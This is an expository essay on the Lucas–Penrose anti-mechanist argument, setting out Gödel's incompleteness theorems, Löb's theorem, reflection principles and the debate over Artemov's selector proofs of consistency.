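# The Lucas–Penrose argument and machine self-correction: whether Gödel's theorems stop a formal system from questioning its own rules

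## Formal systems, machines and Gödel's two theorems

The Lucas–Penrose argument uses a theorem in mathematical logic to try to show that the human mind is not a machine. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a formal system of arithmetic, if it is free of contradiction, cannot prove a sentence stating that it is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this result separates people from machines, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in books of 1989 and 1994. They hold that a person can stand back from any set of rules and judge it, whereas a machine has to work inside the rules that make it up. They oppose mechanism, the thesis that a human mind, at least in its mathematical reasoning, does nothing that some computer program could not do. The dispute raises the question of whether something that runs on fixed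 rules can judge those rules. Judging could mean examining a rule and replacing it, discovering that a rule is faulty, or proving that all the rules are reliable. Gödel's theorem is about the last of these, and it takes further argument to reach any conclusion about a program that merely finds and fixes its faults.

According to Koellner (2018), the precise notion of a Turing machine and Gödel's discovery of incompleteness, both from the 1930s, made the question exact enough to argue about.

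### Formal systems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether any given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. The last formula in the list is the one proved. "T proves A" means that a proof of A exists in the system T, whether or not anyone has written it down.

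The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its vocabulary consists of a sign for 0, a successor sign ′ (so that 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables, and the usual logical signs: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ↔ for "exactly if", ∀ for "for every". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* builds PA from seven axioms and one schema. The seven axioms are dull, which is a virtue in an axiom. Zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, every number except zero is a successor, and four equations fix how to add and multiply. The schema is induction. For every formula φ(x), PA has the axiom

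φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x)

This means that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Each formula φ gives one axiom, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence has this form.

A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines. The axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′ gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The axiom x + 0 = x gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting 0′ for 0′ + 0 in the first line gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

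Checking a proof is routine, but finding out whether a sentence has one is much harder. A program can go through all possible texts in order of length and stop when it reaches a proof of the sentence. If no proof exists, the program runs forever without ever establishing that there is none. For PA, no general method can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent system can be unsound, and Gödel's first theorem provides an example.

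### Coding proofs as numbers

PA's vocabulary has no sign for "formula" or "proof". In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel got around this by coding strings of signs as numbers. He gave each basic sign of his system a number, such as 1 for zero, 3 for the successor sign S, 5 for negation, and 11 and 13 for the two brackets. To code a string, he took the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 … in order, raised each to the number of the corresponding sign, and multiplied the results. The signs in SS0 have the numbers 3, 3 and 1, so its code is 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover SS0 by factoring 1,080.

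The codes get large quickly. In Gödel's system "0 = 0" abbreviates a string of sixteen signs, and the code of that string has more than a thousand digits. Their size doesn't matter, because nobody has to calculate with these numbers. The translation only has to be mechanical in both directions. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a code number in the same way.

The code turns facts about symbols into facts about numbers. For example, "x is the negation of y" becomes a relation between two numbers, which a program can test just as it can test whether one number divides another. Gödel defined forty-five such functions and relations, building each from earlier ones by simple operations, beginning with "x is divisible by y" and ending with "x is a proof of the formula y". The forty-sixth was "x is a provable formula", which involves an open-ended search for a proof. He remarked that it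 was the only one he could not claim to be computable in the same way.

Here ⌜A⌝ is the code number of the formula A. Prf(x, y) is the arithmetical formula that holds exactly if x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y, and Prov(y) is the formula "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)". T can decide Prf for particular numbers by calculation. If n codes a proof of A, T proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝), and otherwise it proves the negation. So whenever T proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝).

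### The diagonal construction

Gödel still needed a sentence that is true exactly if T does not prove it. A sentence cannot contain its own code number, because under the usual codes a string's number is bigger than any number written out in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* shows how to describe the sentence by a calculation instead.

Let A(x) be any formula that expresses a property of numbers. Let B(x) mean that substituting the number x for the variable in the formula with code x produces a sentence whose code has property A. Arithmetic can express this because substitution is a mechanical operation. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code number, k. Replacing x with k in B(x) gives a sentence, D.

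What does it take for D to be true? By the recipe, take the formula with code k, which is B(x), and put k in place of its variable. The outcome is B(k), which is D. So D is true exactly if the code of D has property A, and T is strong enough to prove as much:

T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

Gödel added in a footnote that this construction is not circular. The sentence describes the result of a definite substitution, and that result turns out only afterwards to be the sentence itself. Popular accounts often paraphrase the sentence as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading this too literally, since the construction guarantees only that the sentence and the statement that it is unprovable have the same truth value.

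For the property A, choose "is not the code of a sentence that T proves". The construction then yields the Gödel sentence of T, written G(T):

T proves G(T) ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G(T)⌝)

### The first incompleteness theorem

Let T be any formal system that includes the seven basic axioms. (Induction isn't needed yet.)

Suppose T proved G(T). Then T would also prove Prov(⌜G(T)⌝), because it can verify the proof by calculation. But T would prove ¬Prov(⌜G(T)⌝) from G(T) and the equivalence above, which is a contradiction. So a consistent T does not prove G(T).

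Suppose instead that T proved ¬G(T). By the same equivalence, T would prove that some number codes a proof of G(T). If T is consistent, there is no such number, since T can't prove G(T) as well. T would then have proved a false claim that a number of a certain easily checked kind exists. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so this half of the theorem also needs the assumption that T proves no false existence claims of that kind, which logicians call 1-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a more contrived sentence, one that is true exactly if, for every proof of it, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code.

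So T neither proves nor refutes G(T). If T is consistent, G(T) is also true, because G(T) is true exactly when T does not prove it.

The theorem concerns proof in one system at a time, so it does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. If G(T) is added to T as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves G(T) in one line, though it has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem also does not cover every theory of numbers. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers. The theorem does cover ZFC, the standard system of set theory, in which all ordinary mathematics can be formalized.

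The proof establishes that G(T) is true if T is consistent, and this condition is easy to overlook. Anyone who wants to assert G(T) outright needs grounds for believing that T is consistent, and much of the later dispute over Lucas is about where those grounds come from.

Gödel's work also provides an example of a consistent but unsound system. The system is PA with the false sentence ¬G(PA) added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, so is the new system, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of G(PA) in PA. But the new system is unsound because one of its axioms is false. It proves that some number codes a PA-proof of G(PA), and it also proves of each ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it does not. No finite set of these denials contradicts the claim that such a number exists. Logicians can describe structures in which all the axioms hold, but these contain extra, infinitely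 large "numbers" after all the ordinary ones. Someone who tested this system only by looking for contradictions would never find the error.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Because an inconsistent system proves everything, T is consistent if and only if it does not prove 0 = 1. So let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝).

The proof that a consistent T does not prove G(T) was a short piece of ordinary mathematics. The idea behind the second theorem is that T itself, given a bit more arithmetic than the seven axioms, can reproduce that piece of mathematics. PA has more than enough. To carry the idea out, T and its provability formula must satisfy three derivability conditions, which in their now standard form go back to the logician Martin Löb (1955):

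1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
2. T proves Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).
3. T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).

Condition 1 is the fact about calculation noted above. Condition 2 holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B. Condition 3 requires T itself to prove condition 1, and most of the hard work is in showing that it can.

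Write G for G(T) and P for Prov(⌜G⌝). The derivation runs as follows.

- T proves P → ¬G, which is part of the equivalence that defines G.
- By condition 1, T proves Prov(⌜P → ¬G⌝), and by condition 2 it therefore proves Prov(⌜P⌝) → Prov(⌜¬G⌝).
- By condition 3, T proves P → Prov(⌜P⌝). Chaining the two implications, T proves P → Prov(⌜¬G⌝).
- But P just is Prov(⌜G⌝). So T proves that, given P, both G and ¬G are provable. From G and ¬G together 0 = 1 follows by pure logic, so conditions 1 and 2 yield P → Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝).
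- Turned around, this is Con(T) → ¬P. Since ¬P is equivalent to G, T proves Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G(T), and by the first theorem only an inconsistent T does that. So a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). T also proves the reverse implication, from G(T) to Con(T), so the two sentences are equivalent in T.

Gödel only sketched this argument in 1931, and the first detailed proof, mostly the work of Paul Bernays, appeared in 1939. The conditions matter because the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one writes consistency down. Rosser's trick can be used to define an altered notion of provability that, for a consistent system, picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet a system can prove the sentence that expresses its consistency using Rosser's notion. The same three conditions also lead to Löb's theorem, which determines exactly when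 T proves "if T proves A, then A".

Gödel's theorems do not prevent some other system from proving Con(T). A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. PA plus ¬G(PA) is an example, provided that PA is consistent.

### From programs to formal systems

Gödel's theorems can bear on minds or computers only if they apply to more than the systems logicians deliberately write down. His original paper covered one particular system and related ones. In a 1963 note, quoted by Sieg (2020) in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Gödel credited Alan Turing with a "precise and unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system in general, and said that both theorems now held for every consistent one containing a certain amount of arithmetic. Turing had started from a human clerk who calculates by rote, can take in only a limited number of different arrangements of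 symbols at a glance, and can alter only what he takes in. Turing argued that a very simple kind of machine can do anything the clerk can do. This gave the phrase "a program can check it" an exact meaning.

A formal system can easily be turned into a program that goes through all texts in order, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line of each proof. It is less obvious how to turn a program into a formal system. Suppose a program prints arithmetical sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on without end, and never retracts one. Treating the printed sentences as axioms may not give a formal system, because a formal system must come with a test for whether a sentence is an axiom, and there may be no way to tell whether a sentence that hasn't appeared yet ever will.

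William Craig found the remedy in 1953. In place of the nth printed sentence, use that sentence joined to itself by "and" until it occurs n times:

A₁, A₂ ∧ A₂, A₃ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₃, …

We can test a candidate by counting its repetitions, running the program until it has printed that many sentences, and comparing the last one with the repeated sentence. The test always finishes. Repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content, so the theorems of the new system are just the printed sentences and whatever follows from them by logic. *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) states the general result that any set of sentences a program can list has a set of axioms a program can recognise.

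Lucas wrote that a machine is in essence "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Craig's lemma makes this defensible for a program that prints arithmetical sentences and never retracts them, but the resulting system's "rules" may not resemble anything a person would call a rule of reasoning. Suppose a program simulates a mathematician's brain cell by cell and prints each arithmetical sentence that the simulated mathematician comes to accept. The program's instructions describe cells firing, while the axioms of the matching formal system include sentences such as her seventh conclusion written out seven times. She would cite the principle of induction if asked for her reasons, but it may appear nowhere in the instructions, and it would be among the axioms only as another piece of output, if at all. A student can see why PA's axioms are true by examining them one by one, but examining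 the Craig axioms gives no comparable reason to believe them. They are true if the simulated mathematician was right, and someone would have to establish that separately.

### Never-halts sentences

Lucas, Penrose and their critics argue mostly about one simple kind of sentence. A never-halts sentence states that a given program never halts, meaning that for every number n, the program is still running after n steps. Logicians call these Π₁ sentences, and Penrose calls them P-sentences. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to one. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, halting at the first even number that is not such a sum, and the conjecture is true if and only if this program never halts.

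Con(T) is also a never-halts sentence. Its program goes through all texts in order and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T. G(T) is a never-halts sentence too, and its program searches for a proof of G(T) instead. A result that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that for each never-halts sentence there is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that has no whole-number solutions exactly if the sentence is true. PA is therefore consistent exactly if one particular (very large) equation has no whole-number solutions.

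If a never-halts sentence is false, the program halts after finitely many steps, and even the seven basic axioms are enough to prove that it halts. A consistent system with those axioms therefore never proves a false never-halts sentence. If it proved that a program never halts, and the program halted after 5,000 steps, the system would also prove that the program halts, and so would contradict itself. PA plus ¬G(PA) has the opposite error, because it proves that a certain program halts when that program runs forever.

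A machine can search its own rules for contradictions. If the rules are inconsistent, the search will find a contradiction in a finite time, though perhaps a very long one. If they are consistent, the search never ends, and however long it has run, it cannot rule out a contradiction in the next text. A proof of Con(T) would settle the matter, but by the second theorem, a consistent T does not contain one.

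## What a formal system can and cannot prove about its own rules

Writers often sum up the second theorem by saying that no fixed system can certify all its own principles, that is, prove within itself that they are consistent or sound. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes PA, with provability in T expressed by the standard formula. Then T does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing its own consistency, and for some sentences A it does not prove "if T proves A, then A". These results limit how far T can certify its own principles, but T can still do much else with its rules.

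PA can express its own rules through Gödel's coding, and it can prove general facts about what those rules yield. For example, complete induction is the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. PA's axioms contain only ordinary induction, but applying ordinary induction to "every number below x has the property" gives complete induction. This derivation works for every formula, and PA proves that it does, so "for every formula, PA proves complete induction" is a theorem of PA. PA even proves the second incompleteness theorem about itself, which says that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA).

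A fault can also be found from inside, since a search through T's proofs will eventually turn up a contradiction if there is one. T may also prove ¬Con(T), the statement that T is inconsistent, even if nobody has found a contradiction in it. Such a proof always exposes a fault, because either T is inconsistent or it has proved a false statement.

### Löb's theorem

How much of its own reliability can a system assert? Löb answered this in 1955. Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), "T proves A". Löb's theorem, whose proof uses the same three derivability conditions as the second incompleteness theorem, is then:

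If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

For the proof, suppose that T proves □A → A. The diagonal construction supplies a sentence L, roughly "if T proves this sentence, then A", for which

T proves L ↔ (□L → A)

1. Reading the equivalence from left to right, T proves L → (□L → A).
2. By condition 1, T proves that this implication is provable. Two uses of condition 2 turn that into □L → (□□L → □A).
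3. By condition 3, T proves □L → □□L. With step 2, this gives □L → □A.
4. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □L → A.
5. But □L → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves L.
6. By condition 1, T proves □L. Step 4 now yields A.

The proof uses the assumption about A only at step 4. If we replace "provable" with "true" throughout, that step needs no assumption, and we get Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" appears to prove any A. The argument about provability avoids this paradox because moving from □A to A requires the assumption.

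The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1.

The theorem also applies to other sentences. If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, then it also does not prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". Anyone who uses PA to settle questions takes such conditionals for granted, yet PA proves them only when they are useless because it already proves the conclusion.

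The difficulty lies in the words "there is a proof". For any particular number n, T does prove "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n codes a proof of A, then T proves A, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, T proves by calculation that it doesn't, and again the conditional follows. According to the logician Sergei Artemov in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed this principle, now called explicit reflection, in a 1938 lecture that was not published until 1995. A person would go from these infinitely many conditionals to the general one without noticing the step. T can even prove that this method yields a proof of the conditional for every n. But T lacks the step from "for every n, T proves the conditional" to "for every n, the conditional holds", which again assumes that what T proves is true.

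### Reflection principles

A reflection principle for T is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. If one did, the diagonal construction would yield a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true. The reflection principle therefore has to be stated separately for each formula, not as a single sentence of arithmetic.

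- *Local reflection* for T consists of the sentences □A → A, for every sentence A.
- *Uniform reflection* for T consists of the sentences ∀x(□A(x) → A(x)), for every formula A(x). Here □A(x) means that T proves the sentence that results from writing the number x into the formula.

Uniform and local reflection differ when T proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately, and we can prove that T proves every such instance. Uniform reflection then gives the general statement ∀x A(x), while local reflection gives only the individual instances, which we already had.

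Con(T) is a weak case of reflection. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) notes that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection restricted to sentences of the form "this program never halts", which is why PA plus ¬G(PA) can be consistent and still wrongly prove that some program halts. By Löb's theorem, T can prove local reflection only for sentences it already proves, so a consistent T cannot prove its own uniform reflection principle either.

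### What PA proves about its finite parts

Tarski's result allows a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity, measured by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. If every quantifier in a sentence has an upper limit, a program can decide whether the sentence is true, and arithmetic can express the program's output. For a sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y …", the truth definition begins with the same quantifiers and then refers to the program. This method gives a formula Trₙ for sentences with up to n alternations, and PA proves Trₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for each such sentence A. No single Trₙ covers every sentence of arithmetic, since each is about as complex as the sentences it applies to.

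With these partial truth definitions, PA can prove that any finite part of its own axioms is consistent, a result that goes back to Andrzej Mostowski in 1952. Let F be a finite list of PA's axioms, and choose n large enough for all of them. PA proves each axiom in F, so it proves that each is true in the sense of Trₙ. It also proves that the rules of inference lead only from true formulas to true formulas. By induction on the length of a proof, every line of a proof from F is true, but 0 = 1 is not, so no proof from F ends in 0 = 1. (One gap remains. A proof from F may contain formulas more complex than anything in F, which Trₙ cannot handle. A standard theorem called cut elimination fills it by rewriting proofs so that such formulas disappear.)

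So if PA is consistent, no finite list of axioms has exactly the same theorems as PA. Such a list would follow from finitely many of PA's own axioms, and PA would then prove its own consistency.

Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any contradiction in PA would follow from a finite part of it. PA proves the sentence "for every n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent". To prove Con(PA), it would have to prove "for every n, the first n axioms of PA are consistent". The step from provable to true is an instance of reflection, which PA does not prove.

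### Contrived statements and weak systems

PA does prove some other sentences that look like statements of its consistency, including one based on Rosser's trick. A number p is a Rosser proof of A if p codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. PA proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Some number q codes a proof of ¬(0 = 1), and if PA is consistent, PA can verify by calculation that no number below q codes a proof of 0 = 1. No number above q can be a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because q is smaller and codes a proof of ¬(0 = 1). The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck points out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that the same argument works for many inconsistent systems, provided their first proof of ¬(0 = 1) comes before their first proof of 0 = 1.

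In a 1960 paper, Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms instead. He counted a formula as an axiom if it is one of PA's axioms and all of PA's axioms up to that point, in some fixed order, are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, the extra condition excludes nothing, so the description picks out exactly PA's axioms. PA easily proves that the axioms described this way are consistent, but this means only that the consistent portion of its axioms is consistent. The proof works because a contradiction would use finitely many of the described axioms, and the last of these in the order would count as an axiom only if all of PA's axioms up to it were consistent.

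*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives an even quicker method, which defines "provable*" as "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1". PA can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable*. The definition violates condition 2, because A and A → 0 = 1 may both be provable* while 0 = 1 never is. The derivability conditions therefore give a reason other than taste for dismissing such definitions.

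Dan Willard kept the ordinary notion of proof and weakened the arithmetic, notably in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). His systems take subtraction and division as basic operations, and they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Each includes a self-referential axiom stating that the whole system is consistent, and the hard part is showing that this axiom does not itself make the system inconsistent. Gödel's argument requires numbers that code proofs about proofs, and those numbers grow fast. Repeated doubling, which needs only addition, adds one binary digit at each step, whereas repeated squaring, which needs multiplication, doubles the number of digits. Without multiplication, the system cannot prove that large enough numbers exist. Even so, the versions that keep addition establish consistency only for a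 restricted style of proof.

### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov thinks the usual reading of the second theorem is mistaken, and that PA does prove its own consistency in the sense that concerned David Hilbert, who in the 1920s set out to prove by elementary means that mathematics is free of contradiction. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) gives the proof, and his *Provability of Consistency* (2026) surveys the debate. On his account, Hilbert understood consistency as a claim about each finite derivation. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". The consistency of PA is then the whole series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and Con(PA), which is ∀x C(x), is only one way of compressing that series into a single sentence.

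What would count as a proof in PA of an infinite series? If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation. Artemov regards this as too little, because our reason for expecting every calculation to come out right may lie outside PA. He asks for two things, which together he calls a selector proof. There must be a program s that, given n, produces a PA-proof of the nth sentence, and there must be a PA-proof that s always succeeds:

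PA proves ∀x (s(x) codes a PA-proof of C(x))

Mathematicians accept arguments of this kind. PA proves complete induction in the sense that a procedure yields a proof of it for each formula. In the same way, PA proves that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, because one can compute the coefficients of the product from any two polynomials and then prove the equation.

Artemov's selector relies on the partial truth definitions. Given a number d that codes a PA-proof, it proceeds as follows.

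1. Find an n large enough for Trₙ to cover every formula in the proof.
2. Join all the lines of the proof by "and" into one sentence D. PA proves D, because the proof coded by d already proves each line.
3. Add a PA-proof of D → Trₙ(⌜D⌝). This establishes that every line is true in the sense of Trₙ.
4. Add a PA-proof that 0 = 1 is not true in that sense, and conclude that 0 = 1 is not among the lines.

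All of this is mechanical, and PA proves that it works for every d. The mathematics is not in dispute. PA still doesn't prove Con(PA), because it proves only ∀x □C(x) and would need reflection to get from there to ∀x C(x). For a particular d, explicit reflection does allow the step from □C(d) to C(d), but PA already proves C(d).

Gadsby found that this kind of proof differs from an ordinary one in that the selector uses stronger induction axioms as the formulas in d become more complex. If all the proofs it outputs used only axioms from one finite part of PA, PA could pass from □C(x) to C(x), because it proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts. PA would then prove Con(PA). Artemov calls proofs that stay within a finite part compact, and concludes that the second theorem excludes only compact proofs of consistency.

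Whether PA has then proved its own consistency depends on how consistency is expressed. Artemov argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) that Con(PA) is stronger than the statement that PA is consistent. In some structures that satisfy PA's axioms, "for every x" also covers infinitely large "numbers", which code no real proof. Adding Con(PA) to PA also lets it prove more, whereas adding all the sentences C(n) does not. But this compares a single sentence with a list of sentences that PA already proves. In the same paper, Artemov expresses "every sentence on the list is true" as a sentence of PA and shows that PA proves it equivalent to Con(PA). He also accepts that the list and Con(PA) are equivalent for the ordinary natural numbers.

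Artemov himself describes a worse problem. A cruder selector takes x and checks whether it codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, the selector writes out the calculation as a proof of C(x). If so, it derives C(x) from the proof of 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this program always produces a proof of C(x), so it meets the formal condition just as the elaborate selector does.

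Gadsby gives the general rule, which is due to Aleksandar Ignjatović. A system T can give a selector proof that W is consistent exactly if T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T itself, this condition is Con(T) → Con(T), which is trivially true. Heck made much the same point on a mailing list in 2019 by showing that a weak part of PA proves, for every system containing the basic axioms, that the system proves each of its sentences C(n). The result covers even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov (2019), replying under the same title, objected that Heck had analysed a notion Artemov himself had rejected. Artemov's later papers require an explicit selector, while Heck's definition required only that a proof exist. This changes little formally because, as Gadsby observes, if PA proves that every C(n) has a proof, then a program that searches for the first proof of C(n) is a selector.

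Artemov replies that the crude selector's proof is fake, because the selector would supply C(x) even if x coded a contradiction. A genuine selector, he says, has to come from an informal argument showing *why* no derivation ends in 0 = 1. He adds that his opponents also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's formula as a statement of consistency. This is partly fair, but the derivability conditions give them a formal test that Rosser's formula fails, and Artemov has no comparable test for selectors. Grobner tries to supply one by requiring the selector to extract the finitely many axioms used in d and appeal to a proof that they are consistent. With that definition he extends the result to ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, and to its extensions.

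Both remedies still allow a system to prove something false about its own proofs. Artemov and Grobner state their results for every arithmetical system that includes PA, without assuming that the system is consistent. Let T be PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, and let d be the one-line proof consisting of that axiom. The elaborate selector still runs on d. T proves that the line in d is true in the sense of Trₙ, that 0 = 1 is not, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not in d. Every step is a correct inference in T, but the conclusion is false because 0 = 1 is the only line of d.

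So the existence of a selector proof is no evidence that a system is consistent. Artemov would say that it was never meant as evidence, since the informal argument is what persuades, and formalizing it in PA only checks that it used no assumptions beyond PA's. He grants that its value depends on how far one already trusts the system. This position is defensible but much weaker than his claim in the survey that selector proofs remove a barrier to self-verifying artificial intelligence. A machine can check whether a finished proof ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line, so a certificate is useful only for proofs it has not found yet. For each of those, the selector guarantees only that PA will prove that it does not end in 0 = 1, which PA would also prove if it did.

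The method also has a formal limit, which Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out to Artemov in 2019. PA cannot give a selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. By Gadsby's rule, such a proof would require PA to prove that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem. Using selectors that produce selectors doesn't help, since Gadsby shows that anything provable with two layers is provable with one. PA can give selector proofs of consistency for some systems strictly stronger than itself, but the axioms those systems add are weakened consistency statements.

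The mathematician Timothy Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, doubted from the start that this offered any new philosophical insight, because logicians had long known similar facts about finite parts of PA and of set theory. That seems a little harsh, since the distinction between compact and non-compact proofs shows exactly what the second theorem rules out, although what it rules out is what people wanted.

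### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

Someone who accepts PA uses its axioms and believes its theorems. She also seems to have accepted that whatever PA proves is true, although she can't derive this from PA. According to the implicit commitment thesis, she is already bound to accept such further principles.

Walter Dean's *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015) challenged the claim that anyone who accepts a system must also accept its reflection principle, which states that whatever the system proves is true. Someone's reason for accepting a system may also be a reason to accept nothing stronger. A finitist, for example, may accept a weak arithmetic because she thinks it captures exactly the reasoning that makes no appeal to a completed infinity. That arithmetic cannot prove its own reflection principle, so her reason for accepting the arithmetic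 gives her no reason to accept the principle. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019) that even she has some commitments, such as that the axioms are true. They argue that whether she must also accept full reflection depends on why she accepted the system.

Others have tried to derive reflection from more modest principles. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a framework with two of them. Roughly, swapping one list of axioms for a demonstrably equivalent one should not change a person's commitments, and accepting a list should commit her to the general claim that everything on it holds. Each is harmless by itself, but together they yield uniform reflection. Explicit reflection partly explains why. For every n and every sentence A, T already proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A", so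 she can add all these conditionals to her axioms without gaining a theorem. If she must then accept that they hold for every n at once, she has accepted reflection.

In *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017), Cezary Cieśliński works with what is believable instead of what is true. On his account, someone who has reason to believe every instance of a general statement, and can see that she does, may believe the general statement. This is the step from each case to all cases that T itself cannot take. Dean's finitist can also refuse to take it, and if her system is consistent, refusing will never lead her into contradiction, because a consistent system stays consistent when the negation of a statement it does not prove is added.

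## Lucas's argument, and whether we know that we are consistent

Dean's finitist uses her arithmetic without vouching for it. Lucas thought that a rational person can do both, and that a machine can only do the first. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that mechanism is false:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. The arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some system T.
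2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and it must be consistent. So Gödel's first theorem applies to T.
3. T therefore has a Gödel sentence, G(T), that it does not prove, and the machine cannot produce G(T) as true.
4. We can see that G(T) is true.
5. So this machine is not an adequate model of the mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

Lucas argues that machines are formal systems because a machine has only finitely many types of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. Given enough paper, one could write down a rule of inference for each operation and an axiom for each assumption, and a record of the machine's run would then be a proof. The machine may even contain a randomizing device, such as a counter of radium decays, as long as the device selects only among permitted steps. T then covers everything the machine might produce.

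It may seem odd to say that a machine produces a sentence "as true", so Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, imagines a green light that goes on when the machine endorses a sentence. Whatever truth may mean for a machine, the light goes on for a definite set of sentences. The question is whether that set could match the arithmetical sentences a person accepts.

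### The game against the mechanist

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist must first name one definite machine that he claims is equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas then works out the Gödel sentence of the corresponding system and produces it as true, which the machine cannot do. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine as an axiom, or even add a rule that keeps adding such sentences, but the altered machine has a Gödel sentence of its own.

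Turing had already discussed such an argument in 1950. He granted that every machine fails on some question, but thought this mattered little because a person only beats one machine at a time and there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that he claimed only to be different from machines, not better than them. The mechanist claims that some single machine matches the mind. Lucas can refute this by showing that each machine differs from the mind somewhere, even if the difference is trivial and changes from machine to machine. A person could differ from every machine without there being one sentence on which all machines fail, just as every whole number has a bigger one though no number is bigger than all the others. Lucas is right about this, and if his premises are true, Turing's point does not save mechanism.

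Lucas later became more modest about his general conclusion. His 1961 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, had opened by claiming that Gödel's theorem seemed to prove mechanism false. In his 1990 retrospect on the paper, he offered a method for refuting mechanists one at a time. He separated a "hard negative argument" against any particular machine from a "hand-waving positive argument" that a suitable reply can always be found.

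### Self-criticism without a new part

Towards the end of the 1961 paper, Lucas explains why we might have expected Gödel's theorem to separate minds from machines. When we give a machine its Gödel sentence, we are in effect asking it about its own workings. Lucas allows that a machine could be built to examine its own performance, in a loose sense, but he argues that once it acts on what it finds, it has gained an extra part and is no longer the same machine. A conscious mind, he says, needs no extra part to criticize its own performance, because "it is already complete, and has no Achilles' heel".

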